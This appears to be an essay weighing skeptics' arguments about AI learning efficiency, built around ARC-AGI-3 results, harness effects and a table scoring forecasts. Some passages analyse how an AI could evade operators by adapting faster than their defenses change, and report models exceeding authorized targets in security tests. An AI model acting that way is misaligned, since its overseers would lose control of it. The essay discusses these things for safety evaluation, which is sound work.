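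A process doesn't need to learn efficiently to produce something that does. Natural selection, which Yudkowsky calls unbelievably stupid, produced the human brain. This counters Chollet's point that no person has ever designed a mind greater than their own, if that point is meant to show that it can't happen. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years and a whole planet to experiment on, so its success doesn't show whether a company could afford a similar search.

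The search might be easier than it sounds, because efficient learning is fairly simple to score. A researcher can give a new design examples of an unfamiliar task and count how many it needs to learn the task. Games and puzzles that Chollet's organization built to measure this ability could score designs automatically, and an automated laboratory could then test thousands of them overnight. The laboratory would need safeguards against designs that do well only because they suit those particular tests.

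The knowledge needed for such a search is harder to find. No textbook explains how to build a machine that learns like a person, so the training data can contain only fragments, such as findings from neuroscience and reports of failed attempts. An efficient learner may also look unimpressive until it is built at a large scale. In that case, small tests would reject the right design along with the wrong ones, and a laboratory would need either a huge budget for large tests or a researcher with unusually good judgment. For now, that researcher would probably be human.

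A skeptic who accepts that this could happen can still be right that current systems have little fluid intelligence, but that fact would be reassuring for less time. If only human researchers were looking for the missing ingredient, the wait might be 9 or 16 years by Alexander's rule of thumb. If automated laboratories did the same work seven times as fast, those waits would shrink to about 15 and 27 months, leaving the people responsible for controlling the new system less time to prepare.

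## Rising learning efficiency as a warning sign

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well systems learn unfamiliar tasks, so rising scores might be an early sign of an efficient learner. An early sign would give the people responsible for controlling a new system more time to prepare.

If present AI systems are safe because they acquire skills inefficiently, every gain in efficiency makes them less safe, and efficiency-based skeptics should be the first to worry. Byrnes would agree. Chollet can reply that intelligence is only a tool, but a skeptic who relies on that reply can't cite low efficiency scores as reassurance.

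The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, treats rising efficiency as progress. It describes its mission as guiding researchers, industry and regulators toward AGI.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The first two versions of the test use static grid puzzles. The third, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 short video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or what counts as winning. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, which later levels combine.

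The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as pictures of keys. They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The foundation keeps 110 games private. It made these harder than the public games and deliberately unlike them.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level. The often-quoted human score of 100% therefore means only that some people can solve each game, and a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

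The test measures action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs to finish a level on first seeing the game. If a typical successful person needs h moves and the AI system needs a, the system's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

A system scores 25% if it takes twice as many moves as the person, and 1% if it takes ten times as many. It can earn a little extra credit for taking fewer moves than the person, but not enough to make up for levels it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more, and the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the total.

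To save money, the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number of moves. A system that finished every level just inside that limit would score about 4%, and one that played perfectly on only the first level of each five-level game would score almost 7%. The best models scored 0.5% or less at launch, so they failed to finish most levels, even among the easy ones.

### From under 1% to 100%

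Scores on the original puzzles rose slowly until early 2024 and then quickly. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the winner of the first contest solved 20% of the hidden puzzles in 2020. By early 2024, the best score was about 34%, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold. The best entry in that year's contest reached 55.5%, and OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% in December.

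The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, take people about five minutes on average, compared with 30 seconds for those in the original version. Chollet and colleagues report that the best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored over 90% on both versions, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 contest on December 4. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25%, and that three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize.

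Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3 than on either of the other two. The table gives official scores under two harnesses. The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, while a provider adapter uses the developer's own system for managing the model's memory.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
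| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The models' approach to the games also changed. In May, the foundation reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one common failure, the models understood what a single move did but misunderstood the game as a whole, which ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls "True Local Effect, False World Model". By September, Astra was writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of the board, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

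OpenAI's announcement of Astra quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as calling the model a step change in "how efficiently it learns" to handle new environments. By the skeptics' own reasoning, such a gain in efficiency is a warning sign. Among the skeptics, Gary Marcus came closest to alarm. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that he felt less confident about what new risks might appear and doubted that the world was ready. But he was worried because outsiders didn't know how the system worked, not because it learned efficiently. He also expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

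### Few moves are not few resources

Astra used fewer moves than the median tested person on 96% of levels. Such a run would score above 90% under the foundation's rules, so the finding almost certainly comes from the adapter rather than the standard harness.

The comparison favors Astra in one respect. Participants received $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving moves, so they had little reason to think for long when they could just try something. A model's reasoning between moves isn't counted, so it can work through hundreds of possibilities before it makes a move. Although Astra used moves efficiently, the adapter run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, which is roughly 20 times what the foundation paid people per game.

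Chollet's 2019 formula divides by the sum of priors and experience, whereas action efficiency measures only the experience a player gains inside the game. Suppose a person brings 90 units of relevant knowledge to a game and gains 10 more by playing, while a model brings 490 and gains 8. The model learned from slightly less play. But if both play equally well and the game is equally unfamiliar to them, the person is about five times as intelligent by the formula, because the person's priors and experience total 100 units and the model's total 498.

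Nobody knows the real figure for Astra. It was trained on far more text than any person has read, but the formula counts only information relevant to the task, and most of that text has nothing to do with moving colored blocks. The people in the tests also had decades of experience with physical objects, and many had presumably played video games. The designers tried to equalize priors by restricting the games to basic knowledge. This worked well enough in March, when models trained on much of the internet could hardly finish a level. It works less well if a developer has since trained a model on thousands of similar games.

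A high score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore shows that a system can use what it already knows to work out an unfamiliar game quickly, but not that it acquired this ability efficiently. For someone trying to control the system, the ability matters more than how efficiently it was acquired. An operator who changes a password to lock the system out has to deal with how quickly the trained model adapts, regardless of how much text its training took.

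### Why the harness changes the score

A game can last hundreds of moves, so a player has to remember what it has learned. Under the standard harness, a model keeps the notes it chooses to write but loses the rest of its reasoning after each move, so it may have to work out again on move 50 what it worked out on move 10. The provider adapter preserves the reasoning and compacts older parts of the conversation when it grows too long.

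OpenAI tested these two settings on the public games in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without any change to the model. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

The foundation later ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how long the model thinks before it answers.

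| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when reasoning effort was turned off. Memory therefore contributed more than extra reasoning. Constantin also warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. Under the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain for two months.

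A harness can also hold knowledge about the games, and then the score partly reflects the intelligence of the person who wrote the harness. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games. One of these harnesses, from Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97% in a variant of another game, but in a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. Their 99% came from the easier public games, and they used a second model to rerun any game that scored below 80, so the score doesn't measure learning on first contact.

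OpenAI's adapter, by contrast, works for any long task and only helps a model keep what it has learned. Chollet told The Decoder that different settings for different companies could make comparisons unfair, but that he could accept this "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

The standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the higher score is more relevant to judging danger, since a developer or criminal who wants a capable agent will give it a good memory. A warning system based only on the standard harness would have shown Astra well below human efficiency, even though Astra had already exceeded that level when given two general-purpose features.

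### Small systems that run offline

The foundation's contests limit computing power and forbid internet access, so entrants can't rely on the largest models. In June, a team called Tufa Labs led the ARC-AGI-3 track with an open model of 27 billion parameters that played by writing and running short programs. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the model did worse with tools the team had built by hand than when it improvised. Tufa Labs won the track in December with 72.56%, more than Astra had scored under the standard harness three months earlier.

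*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Each agent tried a few moves at a time and kept files of the rules it had confirmed and the ideas it had ruled out. The model's weights didn't change during play, so all the learning took place in its notes. Byrnes doubts that language models can build on what they discover without changing their weights. Notes were enough here, but a game that takes a person eight minutes is a much easier case than the months of work he had in mind.

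These systems still start from language models that have had enormous training, so a system that starts with almost nothing is a better test of efficiency in Chollet's full sense. CompressARC, which had no pretraining and learned from one puzzle at a time, solved 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer, trained from scratch in an hour and a half, that scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network. It scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle, though it relied on knowledge built in by hand. In the 2026 contest, a model with only 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69%.

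The scores come from different sets of puzzles, and a model trained from scratch may still have practiced on many artificial puzzles. But the scores suggest that learning efficiency is rising even where broad knowledge can't explain the increase. None of these small systems is dangerous. On this one kind of puzzle, the 76-million-parameter model may well be more intelligent than Astra by Chollet's formula, but it can't write an email or break into a computer. Learning efficiency becomes a reason for concern when a system also has wide knowledge and the means to act.

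The larger offline systems come closer to that combination, and the winning entries are open source. This somewhat supports Byrnes's worry that monitoring the largest data centers would not be enough.

### Could practice explain the gains?

The foundation believes practice helped models with the older puzzles. A developer can have a model invent, solve and check millions of puzzles, then train it on the successful reasoning. This training lowers the generalization difficulty of the hidden puzzles. A developer could do the same with games. The foundation tries to exclude systems specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3 from its official scores, but it can't inspect what a company has trained a model on.

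The timing fits this explanation. The leading models scored low on each version of the test at first, and their scores rose only after developers had seen the format. The first three ARC-AGI-3 games had been public since July 2025, and anyone could build imitations of them.

Practice can't explain everything, though. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with no new training, so the official harness had understated the model's ability. The private games also differ from the public ones by design, so a developer who had only the public games to copy would still have to cover a wide range of possible rules. Practice at other work, such as writing and testing software, may instead have taught models a general method for investigating unfamiliar systems. Astra's habit of turning a game into explicit rules looks like such a method. A general method would be closer to what the skeptics say models lack, and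 it should worry them more than practice on thousands of similar games.

A better test would use games in an unpublished format and models that had already finished training. If those models came close to human efficiency immediately, practice on similar games could not be the main reason. If they fell back to 1% and recovered only after six months of new releases, skeptics would have good evidence that the earlier gains came mostly from training on similar games.

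### ARC-AGI-4 and the moving goalposts

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. This may look like moving the goalposts, because Chollet's tests were supposed to show what AI systems lacked, and now that the systems pass, the foundation says they lack something else.

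This is unfair as a complaint about the foundation. Its stated aim in the ARC-AGI-3 paper was to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, which it called "definitionally a moving target". TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) shows that on the day the foundation launched the third version, when every leading model scored below 1%, it was already planning annual versions up to a fifth. A test that every good model passes needs replacing because it can't help researchers compare them.

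The complaint is stronger against anyone who uses the newest test as evidence of safety. A series that always measures what AI can't yet do will always have a recent version with low scores. If a skeptic was reassured by 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March and is reassured by a low score on ARC-AGI-4 next year, no result in between could have counted as a warning. The foundation did set a fixed target for ARC-AGI-3, matching human action efficiency on first contact, averaged over the private games. With the adapter, Astra essentially met it on half of those games within six months. A skeptic who had said in advance that they would start worrying at that target would now have to worry.

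Invention may also be the wrong ability to measure when assessing some dangers. A criminal can do great harm with known methods, and an AI system could evade its operators by quickly learning how their defenses work, without coming up with anything new. ARC-AGI-4 should be more informative about automated AI research, because stored skill helps least with the inventive part of that work.

### What a usable warning would measure

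Human performance at games is a convenient standard, but nothing special happens to safety when a system reaches it. What matters for control is whether a system learns faster than its operators can change the conditions. Suppose the operators change something important every c actions, and the system needs r actions to find a method that works again. If r is less than c, the share of its actions for which it has a working method is

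$$1 - \frac{r}{c}$$

If c is 50 and r is 100, the system never catches up. If r falls to 40, it has a working method 20% of the time, and if r falls to 10, it has one 80% of the time. A system could become ten times as efficient and go from harmless to hard to stop, while a test of its skills under fixed conditions showed no change. The calculation assumes that the system can make mistakes without getting caught, so it overstates the danger when operators disconnect the system at the first sign of trouble.

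A laboratory could measure r directly by having a model break into a simulated network, then having defenders change the network and counting how many actions the model needs to get back in. The defenses would have to be ones the model had not met in training, or the test would measure coverage instead. The test would also need the best available harness, because Astra's results show how much of a model's ability a weak one can hide. Before seeing the results, the laboratory would have to set a threshold and decide what it would do if the model crossed it.

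Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and automated research are based on a model's performance, and the pretraining loss that OpenAI has proposed as the basis for limits also measures performance. None of them depends on how many examples the model needed to reach that performance. These measures are sensible for guarding against misuse, but they would give less warning of the fast learner Byrnes describes, which could learn enough within days to make a safety test out of date.

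Higher efficiency doesn't have to come with worse behavior. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after safety tests later that month, so good behavior in one efficient learner doesn't guarantee it in the next. Companies could reduce the uncertainty by testing a model again after it has spent several days keeping notes on a task, since those notes may give it abilities it didn't have at release.

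## How the skeptics' predictions have fared

A skeptic who says that current methods won't produce a dangerous system is making a forecast, and some of these forecasts are now old enough to check. One of the clearest is in *The limitations of deep learning, and its future* (Chollet, 2017), which appeared two years before Chollet published his formula. He claimed that nobody could train a deep learning model to read a product description and produce the right code, even with millions of descriptions and the code that engineers had written for each.

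He reasoned that a deep learning model can only turn one set of numbers into another through a chain of smooth transformations. Most programs don't work like that, so he thought more layers and more data would help only superficially. He believed deep learning could not do anything that requires reasoning, including programming and applying the scientific method.

He was wrong about programming. Language models could write short working programs from plain descriptions by 2021, and developers now give them much larger jobs. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, tried GPT-6 Astra on practical tasks before its release in September 2026 and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers".

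A defender could answer that Chollet was describing the techniques of 2017, and that a modern coding agent also runs its code, reads the error messages and tries again. That same year, he predicted systems that would combine pattern recognition with search and formal reasoning, as AlphaGo did. He expected them to learn a new task from very little data by building an abstract, program-like model of it, as he thought people do with a new video game. Astra did something similar in ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize observed it writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules. Chollet was less accurate about how developers would achieve this ability. He expected such systems to assemble themselves from a library of reusable program parts, but Astra is a descendant of the language models he doubted.

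### Claims and outcomes

The table scores later claims by Chollet, Byrnes and Yann LeCun, who all argue from how systems learn. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

| Claim | Date | Right if | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet: ARC puzzles will resist systems that rely on stored skill | 2019 | Scores stay low as models grow | Right for about five years |
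| Chollet: scaling up pretraining alone won't solve ARC | June 2024 | Larger models still fail without some new ability | Right; scores jumped when models learned to reason at length |
| Chollet: language models lack the ability to adapt while solving a problem | June 2024 | Systems that adapt do far better | Right |
| Chollet: a language model probably won't score 80% on ARC within a year | June 2024 | None does by June 2025 | Wrong; o3 did after six months |
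| Chollet: language models won't lead to AGI | June 2024 | They stall, or AGI comes from something else | Undecided |
| Chollet: OpenAI has set AGI back by five to ten years | June 2024 | AGI would have come that much sooner without OpenAI | Impossible to check directly |
| Chollet: AGI is about five years away, not ten | August 2025 | It arrives around 2030 | Too early to score |
| Chollet: pretraining has plateaued on true generalization | 2025 | Better pretraining brings no better generalization | Unclear |
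| Chollet: ARC-AGI-3 will last about a year | Early 2026 | No leading model masters it before early 2027 | Wrong; it lasted about six months |
| LeCun: a model trained on text will never learn that an object on a table moves with the table | January 2022 | Text-only models keep failing | Wrong |
| LeCun: accumulating errors make long answers unreliable, and nobody can fix this | March 2023 | Accuracy collapses as answers get longer | Wrong so far |
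| Byrnes: language models will plateau before they transform the world | 2023 | Progress stops | No plateau so far; he now regrets the word |

The skeptics' correct claims were mostly about what AI systems were missing, while their wrong ones were mostly about what language models would fail to do or how soon they would do it. The three successes are closely related, so they are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be.

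Chollet rarely attached probabilities to his claims. He told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" about a score of 80% within a year, but said it might happen. If he meant a 20% chance, one miss isn't surprising. Two such misses would have a 4% chance if they were independent, but they probably weren't, because the same advances in reasoning contributed to both.

Some of his remarks are too general to score. In 2020, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-3, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that language is like an operating system for the mind, a layer on top of cognition. He thought babies think in terms of space, motion and physical actions before they have words. This suggests that a machine trained only on text would miss much of the cognition beneath language. The best models still have trouble with pictures, which fits this idea, but they have learned far more from text than the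 comparison would suggest.

LeCun's claim about the table failed quickly. He argued that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn something so obvious, because no text explains it. Text-only models were answering the question correctly within about a year. His interview may have been in their training data, but models can also handle variations on the example.

His claim about errors is more interesting because the mathematics behind it is correct. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

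$$(1-e)^n$$

LeCun wrongly assumed that a model couldn't recover from an error. Under that assumption, a model that gets one token in 1,000 wrong has a 37% chance of giving a correct 1,000-token answer and almost no chance of giving a correct 10,000-token answer. But reasoning models can notice a mistake and go back. If a model corrects 99% of its errors, only one token in 100,000 is an uncorrected error, and the chance of a correct 10,000-token answer rises to 90%.

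### Right about the ingredient, wrong about the wait

In June 2024, Chollet told Patel that an ordinary language model is frozen when it answers a question and learns nothing from the task in front of it. He thought this kind of learning was missing, and gave the example of a system from a team led by Jack Cole. The team had trained a small language model, with 240 million parameters, on millions of artificial puzzles, and the system then trained further for each test puzzle. It scored about 35%. Chollet said such a model would get 1% or 2% without the further training.

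Patel replied that many believers in scaling agreed that models needed something of this kind but expected it to be fairly straightforward to add. Chollet objected that it was "everything", not a technical detail.

Both sides were partly right. The ability to adapt to new tasks was as important as Chollet said, but OpenAI took only six more months to announce a model with enough of it to pass his test. He had warned that a high score might come from training on huge numbers of similar puzzles, yet in December he accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks. In a 2025 post quoted by Willison, he called the original ARC test the most basic assessment of fluid intelligence possible and said that failing it meant a "near-total inability to adapt".

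Reasoning models therefore give limited support to Chollet's theory and count against his timelines. He deserves credit for saying in advance what would change his mind. He told Patel that he would need to see a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to something truly new, and that this would impress him in any kind of AI. When models began to do this, he shortened his timeline.

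But the models didn't adapt quite as he had described. Cole's system changed its weights for every puzzle, whereas a reasoning model's weights stay frozen and any adaptation happens in the text it writes. The theory was right that a function was missing but was less informative about the mechanism. It also becomes hard to test if its supporters attribute every success to adaptation and every failure to a lack of it.

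Chollet's theory could be entirely correct and AI systems could still acquire fluid intelligence soon, because knowing what is missing doesn't show how long it will take to build. The absence of fluid intelligence is reassuring only if it will last a long time.

His claims about scaling are harder to score after 2024. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that making models larger had run its course and that the field was moving toward systems that adapt to new problems. He was right about the move toward adaptive systems. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, went further, saying that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster the next year, but loss measures prediction, not generalization. Companies also improve pretraining and reinforcement learning in the same release,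 so outsiders can rarely tell which one made a model better at new tasks.

### Chollet's changing timeline

In August 2025, Chollet moved his estimate for the arrival of AGI from around 2035 to around 2030. In February 2026, he predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would last about a year, and warned that scores would rise fast if the large companies targeted it directly.

Astra's results in September surprised him. In a post that a reader quoted in a discussion of OpenAI's announcement, he wrote that the progress had happened "about 2x faster than I anticipated" and that its speed would surprise a lot of people. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese news report, adds that he brought his AGI forecast forward again, but gives no new date. If all progress toward AGI were twice as fast as he assumed in August 2025, his five years would become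 two and a half, and AGI would arrive in early 2028. A single test is weak evidence for that calculation, especially when companies had a reason to target it.

Chollet's shorter timeline also makes it harder to believe his claim that OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) presents that claim as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models. If AGI is due in 2030, it would have come between 2020 and 2025 without the delay, rather than between 2025 and 2030 as his earlier estimate of 2035 implied. Few researchers in 2020 would have said they were that close. The money and computers that followed OpenAI's success also went into the reasoning models that led Chollet to shorten his estimate.

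People disagree about whether language models have led to AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI" and that its co-founder, Mike Knoop, thinks the evidence is lacking. Short games test only a small part of what ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires.

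Even a system that met this definition might not settle the argument, because a skeptic could say that reinforcement learning or the harness made the difference and that the language model hadn't led to AGI by itself. To make the claim testable, Chollet would have to say beforehand how much a system can add to a language model and still count as one.

### How other forecasters did

Like Chollet, many others underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, as what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

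Benjamin Todd also reports forecasts of his own that were too low. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but models had reached 53% a year before that deadline.

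The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In November 2026, Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI improves extremely fast, erred in the other direction. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%.

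Dividing the expected wait by the actual wait puts these errors on a common scale. A ratio above 1 means progress came sooner than the forecaster expected.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: solving a Millennium-level problem | About 30 years | 23 months | About 16 |
| Todd: near-perfect score on FrontierMath | 4–5 years | About 13 months | 4–5 |
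| Chollet: mastering ARC-AGI-3 | 12 months | 6 months | 2 |
| *AI 2027*: a typical measure of progress | 9 months | 12 months | 0.75 |

Chollet's forecasts look fairly good in the table, but the comparison favors him. A one-year forecast can't be wrong by as much as a 30-year forecast, and he was predicting scores on a test that his own organization had designed. The table shows that errors of a factor of two are common in this field, so his misses are not strong evidence against his theory in particular. But the theory doesn't seem to have helped him forecast better than people who simply extrapolated what models could do.

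Todd's forecasts might have been more accurate if he had relied more on the idea that test-time adaptation was the missing ingredient. He explains that AI began to improve faster in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Reasoning models appeared at about the same time as the faster trend. Anyone who believed in the importance of test-time adaptation had good reason to expect that trend to continue once models were capable of it.

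Todd's other mistake, which is relevant to anyone reassured by low test scores, was not fully appreciating that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. On that scale, the rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5% to 7.8% between March and July was larger than the much better-known rise to 62.7% that followed.

### Forecasts of harm

Most of these failed predictions concern what AI systems can do. In his 2017 essay, Chollet also made a forecast about harm. He described a future system that one could regard as AGI, then dismissed a "singularitarian robot apocalypse" as pure fantasy. Later that year, he made a similar case against an intelligence explosion. Because his reassurance didn't depend on AGI being far away, AGI arriving early would not refute it.

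No such catastrophe has happened, but this only weakly supports his view. If AI had a 1% chance of causing one every year, there would still be a 91% chance of none in the nine years since 2017. For most of that time, AI systems were also far too limited to cause a catastrophe, so the absence of one is even weaker evidence about more capable systems.

The skeptics' mistaken predictions about capabilities don't show that a catastrophe is likely. Suppose a catastrophe would require a system that can adapt to whatever its operators do and that tries to resist them. Someone who sees a 10% chance of a system that adaptable within ten years, and a 5% chance that it would try to resist if it existed, should put the risk at 0.5%. If surprising progress raises the first figure to 40%, the risk becomes 2%. A fourfold increase is serious when the outcome is permanent, but the catastrophe remains unlikely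 unless there is also a reason to raise the second figure. Benchmark scores don't provide one, though evidence about how models behave, such as the break-ins during security tests, might.

AI's effects on the world can also lag far behind its capabilities. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, even though they badly underestimated the models' capabilities. The laboratory trial with novices showed a similar gap between models' test scores and their practical effect. Skeptics who mispredicted test scores could therefore still be right about how much damage AI will do.

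The lag is less reassuring where an attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out. The skeptics' errors about programming therefore matter more for judging the risk of cyberattacks than the risk of biological weapons.

Only a forecast about control could distinguish the skeptics from their critics. One example is whether, by the end of 2028, any AI system will keep its access to a computer network for a week while a competent team tries to remove it. The scored table contains no such forecast.
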